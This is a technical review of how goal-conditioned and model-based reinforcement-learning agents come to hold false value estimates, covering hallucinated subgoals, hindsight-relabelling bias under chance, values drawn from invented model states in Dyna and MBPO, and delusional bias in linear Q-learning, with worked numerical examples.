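LEAP, a planner that Nasiriany and colleagues published in 2019, searches for a short chain of subgoals that leads to the final goal, then heads for the first subgoal. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which starts with many candidate chains, keeps those that look shortest, and makes new chains that resemble them. In the delusion experiments, the search ran for ten rounds with 512 chains in each, and a chain had at most three subgoals.

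A single hallucinated subgoal makes the whole chain worthless. If each subgoal had an independent 8% chance of being hallucinated, about 22% of randomly assembled three-subgoal chains would contain at least one, and about 39% of six-subgoal chains would. The search makes the problem worse, because a subgoal that falsely appears close to everything makes any chain that includes it look shorter. Skipper has some protection because its other candidates remain available when the agent strays from the original plan.

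LEAP failed so often on 12-by-12 boards of SwordShieldMonster that the researchers could not analyse the results, so they used 8-by-8 boards. They also counted the hallucinated subgoals in the chosen chains instead of calculating an average distance error, because an evaluator that has learned to reject bad subgoals leaves too few of them in those chains to average.

The pattern of errors resembled Skipper's. The two mixtures with GENERATE left the fewest never-feasible subgoals in the plans, and the two with PERTASK left the fewest subgoals that were infeasible from the current state. All three mixtures also did better on new boards than EPISODE alone.

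On new boards, however, EPISODE with GENERATE ranked first, even though E.2 errors should matter most in this game. Zhao and colleagues think that this mixture gave LEAP the most accurate estimates for feasible targets, whereas GENERATE seemed to have the opposite effect in Skipper. They give no settled explanation for the difference. Success on new boards is an unreliable guide to which false belief a mixture has removed, because the same data also change the estimates for ordinary targets.

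LEAP is also only a partly independent test, because it shares components with Skipper. Zhao reports in his thesis that LEAP's original generator could not handle even a few training boards and that its plans were almost always delusional. The original distance estimator performed poorly even with access to true distances. Zhao replaced both with parts developed for Skipper. The two planners therefore assemble targets into a plan differently, but they generate and evaluate those targets in much the same way. Their agreement suggests that the effect does not depend on one way of planning, but it gives little evidence of whether another team's generator and evaluator would behave the same way.

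### A game without temporary dead ends

In RandDistShift, the simpler game, the agent only has to cross the lava to reach a goal. This is equivalent to SwordShieldMonster with the agent holding both items from the start, so E.2 errors cannot occur, although the generator can still propose targets that are never feasible.

If each kind of data works by filling the gap it was chosen to fill, PERTASK should lose much of its advantage in RandDistShift and GENERATE should do well. Skipper's results matched this prediction. EPISODE with GENERATE produced the smallest E.1 errors and the highest success on new boards, whereas EPISODE with PERTASK had the highest success in SwordShieldMonster. Even EPISODE alone did well in RandDistShift, probably because that environment lacks the most common source of delusional plans.

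Both GENERATE and PERTASK make the training data more varied, and varied data often help a network generalise. The reversal is evidence that variety is not the whole explanation, because variety alone gives no particular reason for one mixture to do better in the game with temporary dead ends and the other to do better in the game without them. Variety may still account for part of the improvement over EPISODE alone.

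The two games also differ in size, which weakens the contrast. SwordShieldMonster has about four times as many states, because each position of the agent can occur with any of the four combinations of items. In the earlier calculation, cutting the number of states to a quarter would raise PERTASK's rate of arrivals from one move in 300 to one in 75. PERTASK alone did less damage in RandDistShift, and Zhao suggests the smaller state space as a possible reason. A closer control would be a version of SwordShieldMonster in which the agent can put the items down, because the agent could then return to every class while the number of states stayed the same.

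LEAP's results in RandDistShift resembled Skipper's, and the added data helped more than it had in SwordShieldMonster. But LEAP did not show Skipper's reversal, because EPISODE with GENERATE had already been its best mixture in SwordShieldMonster. The main evidence for matching data to errors is therefore the measured errors and the choice of targets, which changed with the training data in both planners. The success rates support it less consistently.

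### How far the causal claim reaches

There is strong evidence that the composition of the training data causes the errors in these games. The evaluator's design and the share of EPISODE data stay the same across the three mixtures, and the errors change in the expected direction when the rest of the data changes. Ground truth is available for every target, so the researchers did not have to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour.

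The evaluator affects where the agent goes, which determines what enters the replay buffer. An agent with a better evaluator may therefore collect better experience, which would improve the evaluator further. Changing the relabelling method thus also changes the experience the agent collects during training. This feedback is still an effect of the original change, but it makes the direct effect of relabelling harder to measure.

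In two other experiments, the researchers removed the feedback by having the agent move at random, so the evaluator could not influence the experience it learned from. They also expanded each target from a single state to include the states one step away, for up to five states in total. In SwordShieldMonster, the evaluator with GENERATE and PERTASK had lower errors for feasible targets and for both kinds of infeasible target. In RandDistShift, its estimates also approached the ground truth. The improvement therefore does not depend on the agent finding better routes.

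Zhao and colleagues claim on their conference poster that more training cannot fix the original errors. The experiments support this claim less directly, because a run of 1.5 million moves cannot show what would happen after a billion. The claim relies instead on the argument about missing pairs. The mixtures show that an evaluator can learn much better estimates within the same number of moves if it trains on different pairs.

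The results also do not establish that poor data are the only source of such errors, because every mixture used the same update rule. If the rule did not raise the estimate for an unreachable target, the evaluator would learn nothing even from PERTASK's impossible pairs.

### From grid worlds to other agents

Zhao regards the narrow range of environments as the main limitation. The games are small grids that the agent sees in full, and their rules stay the same between training and testing while the layout changes. He would have liked to include environments with more complex features and a wider range of planners. The 2024 paper, its 2025 revision and the thesis also come from the same research group and largely describe the same experiments, so their agreement is not independent replication.

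PERTASK also depends on the agent returning repeatedly to the same 50 boards, which gives it many episodes from which to draw targets for each board. If an agent met every environment only once, it would have no other episodes to use, and PERTASK would offer nothing beyond EPISODE.

The distance update also needs a test for whether a move has reached the target. In a grid, the test can check whether the state matches the target exactly, but with camera images or continuous positions, two observations of the same place are rarely identical. If the test is too strict, no move would ever count as an arrival and reachable targets would look infeasible, while a test that is too loose would count near misses as arrivals and could make an infeasible target look close.

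The researchers met this difficulty when they added their evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns partly from sequences of states imagined by its own model. DreamerV2 has no test for whether it has reached a target, so they built one. The test treats two states as equivalent if their internal representations are close and the agent predicts similar values, rewards and discounts for them. A fixed threshold on ordinary distance did not work well because the parts of a representation vary on different scales, so they used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each part normally varies and how the parts vary together.

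They tried this version on Atari video games, where no one can compute the true distances, so they compared the estimates with the number of steps between states in recorded and imagined sequences. The two roughly agreed. In preliminary runs of 100,000 interactions, this version performed negligibly better than the original DreamerV2. Zhao suggests that the agent's representations take much of training to settle, leaving the evaluator too little time to adapt to them. The group lacked the computing power for the longer runs that could test this.

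## Taking a lucky outcome for a reliable one

Hindsight relabelling can also create a false belief about a target that the agent can reach and often trains on. When the result of an action depends on chance, relabelling stores a copy of each lucky success under the target it hit, but stores copies of each failure under a different target. The records for the target that was hit then contain too many successes, so the agent overestimates its chance of reaching that target.

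### One thousand gambles

Suppose an agent's goal is to reach a platform, and one of its actions is a jump that lands there one time in ten. Landing anywhere else ends the episode. The agent makes 1,000 jumps, and 100 succeed. It stores each attempt once with the platform as the goal and four more times with the landing place as the goal.

Each jump is stored once with the platform as its goal and four more times with the place where the agent landed as its goal. The 100 successful jumps landed on the platform, so all 500 of their records are successes at reaching it. The 900 failed jumps add only 900 failures to the platform's records, because their 3,600 relabelled copies are stored as successes at reaching the places where those jumps landed. The platform therefore has 1,400 records, 500 of them successes, and the agent estimates its chance of reaching it at 0.36, although the true chance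 is 0.10.

The agent might also have a 16-step route to the platform that always succeeds. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the sixteenth action is worth 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. A jump gives the reward immediately but succeeds only one time in ten, so its true value is 0.10. The agent values it at 0.36 and therefore jumps. It would make the same mistake with any route of 11 to 22 steps that always succeeds.

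Further practice does not help. Ten thousand jumps would give about 5,000 successes in 14,000 records, which is the same share. The belief is a delusion even though the agent tries the jump constantly and its buffer contains every failure. If the jump succeeds with probability p and the agent makes k relabelled copies of each attempt, the share of successes in the platform's records is

p (1 + k) / (1 + kp)

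| True chance of success | Estimate with 4 copies | Estimate with 8 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hindsight relabelling can make a Q-learning agent mistake a lucky outcome for a reliable one, because it picks the target after the outcome is known. Q-learning averages over the next states in its data, so those states must appear in their true proportions. But among the records for any one target, the transitions that led to it are over-represented.

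### The freeze action and the deterministic case

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves two theorems about when this happens. The first applies to any environment with finitely many states, plus an added action that sends the agent to a random state, each equally likely, and freezes it there for good. If learning has settled, so that the average update no longer changes any estimate, the agent overestimates the value of the freeze action for every target and from every state in which it can still move. The theorem assumes that the agent tries every action and visits every state, so poor exploration does not explain the error.

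The error can be larger here than for the platform. Suppose there are ten states and the agent uses the freeze action 1,000 times for each of the ten targets. About 1,000 of the 10,000 jumps land on any given target, which adds 4,000 relabelled successes to the 100 successes and 900 failures from attempts at that target. The estimated chance of success is then 4,100 in 5,000, or 0.82, while the true chance is 0.10. The estimate is too high because it includes copies of lucky arrivals from attempts at all ten targets.

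Blier and Ollivier say that such an agent learns always to choose the freeze action, but the theorem proves only the overestimate. With the numbers above, the agent would still choose a guaranteed two-step route, worth 0.9, over the freeze action. It would narrowly prefer the freeze action to a three-step route, worth 0.81.

The second theorem covers deterministic environments, where the state and action determine the next state. If the agent can also reach every target from every starting state, relabelling causes no bias, and in a finite environment learning can settle only on the correct values. Every record of an action taken in a given state has the same next state, so choosing the target afterwards cannot change the mix of outcomes. The bottom row of the table shows this case.

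The proof uses the condition about reachable targets to ensure that every combination of state, action and target receives some training. SwordShieldMonster breaks this condition because the agent can never put an item down, so the theorem does not cover that game, even if every move has a fixed result. Some estimates in the game may be wrong because they are never trained, whereas chance causes errors by training estimates towards the wrong value.

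### Learning without relabelled outcomes

Blier and Ollivier tested the freeze action in a space that wraps around at its edges, where each ordinary action moves the agent along one axis with some random noise. In four dimensions with the freeze action, the agent with relabelling failed to learn, while Q-learning without relabelling succeeded. Without the freeze action, the agent with relabelling learned fastest, even though every move was still noisy. This is probably because the agent can correct a small displacement on its next move but cannot undo a freeze.

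Dropping relabelling altogether does not always work. In six dimensions, Q-learning without it failed because the agent almost never hit a target. The researchers therefore proposed δ-DQN, which splits each update into two parts. The first treats the agent's current state as a target it has reached, so the agent always has something to learn from. The second passes value back from the next state, using a target drawn independently of the outcome.

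δ-DQN has no bias under chance, but its updates vary a great deal. It learned nothing in FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube to a target and which relabelling solves easily. It also failed in the wrap-around space above 15 dimensions, where relabelling still worked.

### USHER: weighting the records

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) kept relabelling and corrected the proportions. It gives each record an importance weight equal to the true frequency of its outcome divided by that outcome's frequency in the training data. For the platform, a success gets a weight of 0.10/0.36 = 0.28 and a failure gets 0.90/0.64 = 1.4. The 500 successes then count as 140 and the 900 failures as 1,260, which brings the estimate back to 140/1,400 = 0.10.

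The true frequency isn't available to the agent, so USHER trains a network to estimate how likely a target was to come up later in the episode, both before and after the result of the move is known. USHER then estimates the weight from these two probabilities. A successful jump raises the chance of reaching the platform from one in ten to certainty, so the record of that jump gets less weight. Relabelling alone never pairs a failed jump with the platform, and weighting can't make up for missing records, so USHER also mixes in some targets drawn at random.

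Bai and colleagues published an earlier correction in 2021 that also used importance weights. Schramm and colleagues argue that its derivation is wrong because it assumes that the next state does not depend on the chosen target. Under relabelling, the next state does depend on the target, and this dependence causes all of the bias.

In a continuous space, a robot almost never lands on exactly the same point twice, so a relabelled record almost never carries the exact target the agent was aiming for. Schramm and colleagues prove that plain relabelling can then still give correct values for the intended targets, if the value function takes the target that guided the agent and the target used for scoring as separate inputs. But a neural network generalises between neighbouring targets, and the relabelled records for those neighbours contain too many successes. The researchers therefore correct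 the estimates for all targets.

They compared USHER with plain relabelling on tasks with and without chance events.

| Task | Chance event | Plain relabelling | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a short and a long route | The short route has a 75% chance of stopping the robot | Takes the short route | Takes the long route |
| Car at a traffic light | The light starts on a random colour | Drives through red | Waits |
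| Robot throwing a ball | 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | An obstacle may block the short path | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Wheeled robot, physical, path blocked | As above | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Three robot-arm tasks, including FetchPush | None | Equal | Equal |

The grid gives the clearest evidence about beliefs, because the researchers could check the learned values against the correct ones. USHER and ordinary Q-learning both converged to the correct values, while plain relabelling overestimated the reward. The physical test gives the weakest evidence, because a difference of two successes in ten trials could easily be luck. The robot also replayed action sequences worked out in simulation, so it could not react to what it encountered.

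The correction also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing robot task violates this assumption because the wind is set at the start of each episode and the agent cannot observe it. USHER underestimated its reward there but still outperformed plain relabelling.

Each update takes about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as plain relabelling. Schramm and colleagues found this tolerable because simulation took up most of the training time. Extreme weights make learning unstable, but limiting them can leave some bias in the estimates. The researchers got the best performance with weights kept roughly between 0.77 and 1.3. Those limits would leave the platform estimate at 0.25, and the agent would still prefer the jump to the route worth 0.21. Limits of 0.5 and 2 would lower the estimate to 0.17, and the agent would take the route. In most of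 their environments, limits wider than these left negligible bias.

### ARCHER: changing the rewards

"Hindsight bias" has had other meanings in this literature. In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) used the term for a mismatch between an action and its new target. If an agent reaches for a cup but touches the table, the relabelled record pairs its movement with the table as the target. Its policy would probably have chosen a different movement if the table had been the target from the start. Lanka and Wu therefore made the rewards in relabelled records larger than those in the original records, to push the policy towards the recorded actions.

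ARCHER was tested on two simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a point or flicks a spinner to a set angle. Averaged over five runs, it learned faster than plain relabelling, though plain relabelling sometimes caught up later. Lowering the relabelled rewards slowed learning. Both effects appeared whether the agent received −1 for each step without success or +1 for success, which is evidence that ARCHER does more than change the effective learning rate. The method adds two reward weights to choose, and the resulting values mix two scales of reward.

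Neither task contained a chance event like the freeze or the wind, so the results don't show that ARCHER corrects beliefs about luck. The platform example suggests that it would not. Doubling the relabelled rewards raises the estimate for the jump from 0.36 to 0.64. If the agent relabels the certain route in the same proportion, the estimate for that route rises from 0.21 to 0.37. Both estimates are then further from the truth, and the jump's is still higher.

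The mismatch that Lanka and Wu described remains a practical problem. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over every step so far. The median product was about two trillionths, and 16.6% of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The method therefore uses only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94, although this introduces some bias. It adjusts for the change of instruction but not for the effect of chance.

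*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) addresses another fault, which can occur even without randomness. If a robot fails to touch a box, the box stays where it was, and relabelling treats the useless movement as if it had put the box there. Manela and Biess delete any relabelled record whose target was already met before the action.

### How much chance there is in practice

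The main defence of relabelling is that many robotic tasks are nearly deterministic. Blier and Ollivier offer their second theorem as an explanation for the method's success on standard control tasks, and USHER's equal results on the robot arms are consistent with this. In Schramm and colleagues' test of a car with noisy controls, plain relabelling did well at low noise and overestimated more as the noise grew. In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) avoided the problem by studying only deterministic environments, so that they could isolate a different bias.

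The defence is weaker for long tasks with irreversible accidents. A robot with a 1% chance of a permanent breakdown at each of 50 steps completes about 61% of its journeys. If relabelling inflated the apparent chance of surviving each step from 99% to 99.8%, as it does for a one-step gamble, the agent would expect to complete about 90%.

Relabelling is still widely used, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) calls Hindsight Experience Replay its most common form. Much of the recent research on chance outcomes is about offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record and cannot try an action again. *GTRL* (2026) describes the same overvaluing of lucky outcomes and divides existing remedies into those that change the distance the agent estimates and those that, like USHER, change the relabelled data.

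*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related optimism in methods that estimate the value of states but not of actions. Such a method learns that one state led to a better one but can't tell whether the action or luck was responsible. In a maze with random teleports, the paper's own methods compared less favorably with an established method that does estimate the value of actions. The paper leaves a fix to future research.

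*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled test, using five versions of one maze with zero to four active "black holes". Each hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random. The robot that gathers the training data is guided by a route planner that ignores the holes. All five versions have the same walls and exits, so the amount of chance can vary without changing the layout.

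## Learning values from states that the agent's model invented

Hindsight relabelling edits records of the agent's real steps. Some agents also train on steps they simulate with a learned model of the environment. If a simulated step ends in a state that does not exist, the agent can still use that state's value to update its value estimate for a real state.

### Dyna

Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, uses simulated experience to save real experience. After each real step, the agent does the following:

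1. It makes the usual Q-learning update.
2. It trains its model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward.
3. It draws a state from its past, picks an action and runs the model to get a result.
4. It makes a Q-learning update from that result, as if the step had really happened.

The agent can repeat the last two steps many times before it acts again. In the three-cell corridor, the first exit changed only the estimate for C, and the reward took two more runs to affect the estimate for A. A Dyna agent could update A's estimate right after the first exit by using simulated steps. In a maze described in a 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Dyna needed 62,000 real steps to learn the best policy, while Q-learning needed 531,000. Dyna made about six times as many updates as Q-learning, which is worthwhile when real steps are slow or expensive.

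Early Dyna agents worked in small, deterministic environments, and their model was a table of what had followed each action. Such a table can return only states the agent has seen, whereas a neural network can also return states that don't exist in the environment. In his master's thesis, *Chasing Hallucinated Value*, Jafferjee (2020) points out that a perfect model is hard to learn even for Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

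### The Hallucinated Value Hypothesis

In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) proposed that an agent learns a worse policy if its simulated updates move the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. They called this the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. Some simulated states are invented, and the agent can never visit them to find out what they are worth, so their estimated values depend on initialisation and on how the network generalises.

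Suppose a corridor has an exit at its left end, with a reward of 1, and a wall at its right end. The agent needs 12 moves to leave from L, the last cell before the wall, so with a discount of 0.9 the true value of L is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. If the agent moves right from L, it hits the wall and stays in L. But the model has learned from the rest of the corridor that moving right shifts the agent by one cell, so it predicts that the agent will move to W, a cell inside the wall. The estimated value of W is still its arbitrary starting value of 0.5.

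Repeated simulated updates then push two real estimates up:

- Moving right from L rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
- Moving right from K rises to 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 0.41.

Moving left is worth only 0.31 from L and 0.35 from K, so an agent in either cell heads for the wall and keeps pushing against it.

Real experience lowers these estimates. A bump leaves the agent in L without a reward, so the backed-up value is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for moving right falls from 0.45 to about 0.43. If the agent made only real updates from then on, eight bumps would bring the estimate below 0.31 and the agent would turn round. But if one simulated update towards W follows each bump, the estimate settles into alternating between 0.41 and 0.43, so the agent never turns round.

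The agent's data contradict the false belief here, and the update rule responds, but the simulated updates undo the correction for as long as the model keeps predicting W. If the model learned from the bumps, it would stop predicting W, and the estimates for L and K would recover. Jafferjee and colleagues accept that this may happen in a simple maze, but they consider it unreasonable to expect a model of a complex environment to correct all its errors.

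### Running the model backwards

Some Dyna agents simulate forward in time and others simulate backward. A forward model predicts the next state from a state and an action. A backward model, or predecessor model, predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it.

A backward model can invent W too. Given L and the action "left", it may predict that the agent came from W. The update then sets the value of moving left from W to 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28. This does no direct harm, because the update uses the value of a real state to change the value of an invented one, and the agent never has to choose an action in W.

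The problem returns if the agent runs the model back another step. The model may predict that the agent reached W by moving right from L. A one-step update would then use the value of W, which may still be 0.5, and raise the estimate for L to 0.45 again. A multistep update instead adds up the rewards along the simulated path and uses the value of the real state at its end. The path from L to W and back to L gives 0.9² × 0.31 = 0.25. The true value of bumping into the wall is 0.28, so the error is small and the agent still prefers to move left.

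Jafferjee and colleagues compared four combinations of direction and update. Three were already in use, and the researchers introduced the fourth, multistep predecessor Dyna. The table also includes a version of the one-step backward method that never runs the model backward more than once.

| Variant | State whose estimate changes | State whose value it uses | Can move real states towards simulated ones? |
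|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | The latest state on the path | The next simulated state | Yes |
| Forward, multistep | The real state where the path starts | The latest simulated state | Yes |
| Backward, one-step, repeated | The newest predecessor | The predecessor simulated just before it | Yes |
| Backward, one-step, run once | A simulated predecessor | A real state | No |
| Backward, multistep | The newest predecessor | The real state at the end of the path | No |

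### BorderWorld and three standard tasks

In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) tested all five variants in BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre and nothing elsewhere, and it can never enter the border cells. The researchers supplied a model that was perfect except that it predicted steps into the border and between border cells. They also set every starting value to 1 so that the border looked attractive. Each agent took 250,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs.

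The three variants that can update the values of real states towards those of simulated states gained a little reward early on and then almost stopped improving, while the other two collected far more. After 100,000 steps, the first three had high values for real cells near the border. The only real reward was in the centre, so these values must have come from the invented cells.

In the two failing one-step variants, the values of the border cells had begun to fall because these methods also update simulated states. The false values might therefore have disappeared eventually, but the agent would have behaved badly in the meantime. The forward multistep method left the border values almost unchanged.

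BorderWorld shows that invented states alone can ruin a policy, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose both the flaw and the starting values to produce the problem. They therefore trained neural-network models on 100,000 recorded steps from each of three standard tasks, Cartpole, Catcher and Puddleworld. This time the starting values were random, so an invented state could be valued too high or too low.

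With these models fixed, multistep predecessor Dyna did best in all three tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three variants at risk did worse than Q-learning, which uses no simulated data. Each variant makes the same real updates as Q-learning, so the simulated updates must have done harm. But in Cartpole, only the forward multistep variant failed to beat Q-learning.

The one-step backward method is a useful control because it avoids updates towards invented states but lacks the multistep method's other advantages. It did well in Cartpole and Catcher but did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it carries reward back too slowly. Some of the multistep method's success may therefore come from spreading reward faster. The researchers did not measure how many invented states the learned models produced in these tasks, so the evidence for the hypothesis is less direct than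 in BorderWorld.

They also let the models keep learning while the agent acted. This mostly helped the forward methods, but some backward ones got much worse. Multistep predecessor Dyna stayed ahead in Catcher and Puddleworld, while the differences in Cartpole shrank. Aminmansour and colleagues give a reason why further learning may correct only some errors. The agent heads towards invented states with high values and collects the data that would correct the model there, but it avoids those with low values and so never collects the data that would correct them.

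When two states lead to the same next state, a backward model has to predict which one the agent came from. The correct prediction depends on how often the agent's policy visits each state, so it changes as the policy changes. The researchers partly avoided this problem by collecting the models' initial data under a fixed policy, but they did not solve it in general.

### Rejecting simulated steps

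An agent can also keep its forward model and discard the bad predictions. Zhao and colleagues tried this with one-step Dyna in SwordShieldMonster, using the evaluator they had trained on relabelled and generated targets. They treated each simulated next state as a target the agent should reach in exactly one move. If the evaluator assigned a low probability to a distance of one, the agent skipped the update.

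A Dyna agent can reject a whole batch of simulated steps and lose only some training, whereas a planner that rejects all its targets still has to act.

The version with the evaluator had smaller errors relative to the exact optimal values and performed better on the 50 training boards. The share of rejected updates levelled off as the model and the evaluator learned. The results in RandDistShift, the game without items, were consistent with these findings.

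This is good evidence that false transitions were distorting the values. However, the evaluator rejects not only invented states but also a real state that is two moves away, because the agent could not have reached it in one. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the harm done by invented states from the harm done by real states in the wrong place. The evaluator also doesn't check the predicted reward, which mattered a great deal in simulated robots.

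### Simulated robots and a perfect model

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), published in 2019, is a widely used descendant of Dyna. It adds simulated steps to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an established method that learns only from real steps. By default, 95% of MBPO's training data are simulated.

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO on two collections of simulated control tasks that run on the same physics engine, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. MBPO matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks, but on six of 15 DeepMind tasks it never did better than a random policy. ALM, another descendant of Dyna with a different design, showed the same contrast between the two collections.

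The model's errors were part of the problem. They settled below 25% in the Gym tasks but above 25% in the six failed tasks, and above 100% in those with a one-legged hopping robot. When the researchers varied the share of simulated data in two of the failed tasks, returns fell as the share rose. In humanoid-stand, where a humanoid robot has to stand up, even a small share severely reduced returns.

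They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors and so can't invent a state. This version learned in tasks where the one with the learned model had failed completely, but in four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. This suggests that false predictions were not the whole problem, because removing them should otherwise have let the agent beat SAC, as MBPO had in Gym.

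Some of the remaining damage came from heavy training. MBPO makes 20 updates for each real step, while SAC makes one, and networks that train this much can lose their ability to learn. The researchers periodically reset the networks that hold the policy and the values. MBPO then beat ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot and improved on one humanoid task, but it still failed on the rest. SAC also improved with resets and generally stayed ahead of MBPO.

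### Wrong rewards in real states

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) closed most of the gap between the two collections, which their 2024 paper had concluded was fundamental. They studied seven DeepMind tasks in which MBPO had failed. They simulated only one step at a time, so errors could not build up along a path, and found two faults in how the model learned.

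The first problem was that MBPO trains one model to predict both the next state and the reward, which can differ greatly in scale. With a simple squared error, for example, an error of 1 in a joint's speed adds four times as much to the loss as predicting 0 when the reward is 0.5. In humanoid-stand, the model learned to predict rewards near zero even though the recorded rewards were well above zero.

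This error can also occur when the model predicts the next state correctly but gets the reward wrong. Suppose reaching an exit gives a reward of 1, but the model predicts 0. If 95% of the updates for that step are simulated, the average reward in training is 0.05. In some of the failed tasks, the value estimates fell to around minus 100 million, although every reward was between 0 and 1.

The second fault was that the model predicted the change in state instead of the next state. This is common and works well when states change smoothly, but in humanoid-stand it made the model's predictions much more uncertain.

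The researchers put rewards and states on comparable scales and had the model predict the next state directly. Rescaling alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone did little. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven tasks and kept its strong results in Gym. The perfect-model test, where error-free predictions often failed to beat SAC, used a different mix of tasks, including some in which MBPO had already done well. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, but they can't be combined to calculate what share of the damage came from the model.

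Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two methods that try to discard unreliable simulated data. M2AC keeps the half of the simulated steps on which its networks agree most, and lowers the rewards of those steps according to how uncertain the networks are. MACURA rejects any step whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On humanoid-stand, neither method did better than a random policy until the underlying model was repaired. Agreement is a poor test when all the networks have learned from the same badly scaled data, since they may agree on a wrong reward. M2AC's penalty also only lowers rewards, so it can't correct rewards that are already too low. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune either method exhaustively, and they report this comparison for only one task.

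The repair did not fix two tasks, both of which use the hopping robot, and invented states may matter again there. The robot's contact sensor changes abruptly when its foot touches the ground, but the model predicts each reading with a single bell curve. If the foot might or might not be touching, the curve can centre on a reading between the two cases that the sensor seldom or never gives. When the researchers removed the sensor from the robot's observations, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but still did worse at hopping.

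## A four-state problem in which the learner counts on actions it cannot combine

A Q-learning agent can try every action in every state, record every outcome correctly and still settle on a poor policy. This happens when its updates rely on combinations of actions that its approximator, the formula or network that produces its estimates, cannot choose together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) named this error delusional bias and demonstrated it in a problem with only four states in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

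### The problem and its features

The states form a row, and the agent starts in state 1. Action 2 moves the agent to the next state, except in state 4, where it earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode. In state 1, action 1 earns a reward of 0.3 and has a 0.1 chance of taking the agent straight to state 4. In the other states, action 1 ends the episode with no reward. There is no discounting.

Each pair of state and action is described by two fixed numbers, called features. The agent estimates the pair's value by multiplying each feature by a learned weight, w₁ or w₂, and adding the results, rather than storing values in a table.

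| State | Action | Result | Features | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Earns 0.3, then moves to state 4 (10%) or ends (90%) | (0, 1) | w₂ |
| 1 | 2 | Moves to state 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 1 | Ends | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Moves to state 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | 1 | Ends | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | Moves to state 4 | (−1, 0) | −w₁ |
| 4 | 1 | Ends | (0, 1) | w₂ |
| 4 | 2 | Earns 2, then ends | (−1, 0) | −w₁ |

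The agent chooses the action with the higher estimate, or action 1 if the estimates tie. It chooses action 2 in state 2 only if 0.8w₁ is above 0, so w₁ must be positive. It chooses action 2 in state 3 only if −w₁ is above 0, so w₁ must be negative, and therefore no setting of the weights makes it choose action 2 in both states.

Without this restriction, the best policy would take action 2 everywhere and earn 2. The best policy the agent can express takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Weights of −2 and 0.5 produce this policy and give the exact value of the action the policy takes in each of the four states.

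Q-learning doesn't find these weights. When the agent explores by choosing both actions equally often, its weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. In state 4, its estimates are 0.279 for action 1 and 0.235 for action 2, so the agent gives up the reward of 2. Its policy is worth 0.3.

### How the updates undercut each other

Suppose the agent starts with the ideal weights, −2 and 0.5, and takes action 2 in state 2. It arrives in state 3, where its highest estimate is 2, so the backed-up value is 2. Its estimate for the action it took is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6, which is 3.6 below the backed-up value. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises w₁ by 0.1 × 0.8 × 3.6 = 0.288, to −1.712.

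But the estimate for action 2 in state 3 is −w₁, so the same update lowers it from 2 to 1.712. Updating toward the high value in state 3 therefore reduces that value. If w₁ rose above zero, the agent would stop choosing action 2 in state 3, and the high value that prompted the update would be gone.

Experience in state 4 pulls w₁ the other way, because action 2 has the same features there as in state 3 and really does earn 2. At the weights where Q-learning settles, the average pushes on w₁ cancel out:

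| Action 2 in | Estimate | Backed-up value | Average push on w₁ per episode, before the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −0.19 | 0 | +0.08 |
| State 2 | −0.19 | 0.24 | +0.08 |
| State 3 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| State 4 | 0.24 | 2 | −0.15 |

Lu and colleagues then changed only the update for action 2 in state 2. Since the agent can't combine that action with action 2 in state 3, they used the value of action 1 in state 3, which is 0. The weights settled at about −0.308 and 0.282. Action 2 now has the higher estimated value in state 4, and the policy's value is 0.5. This is good evidence that the incompatible actions caused the failure, although the margin is small and the estimate for the reward of 2 is still only 0.308.

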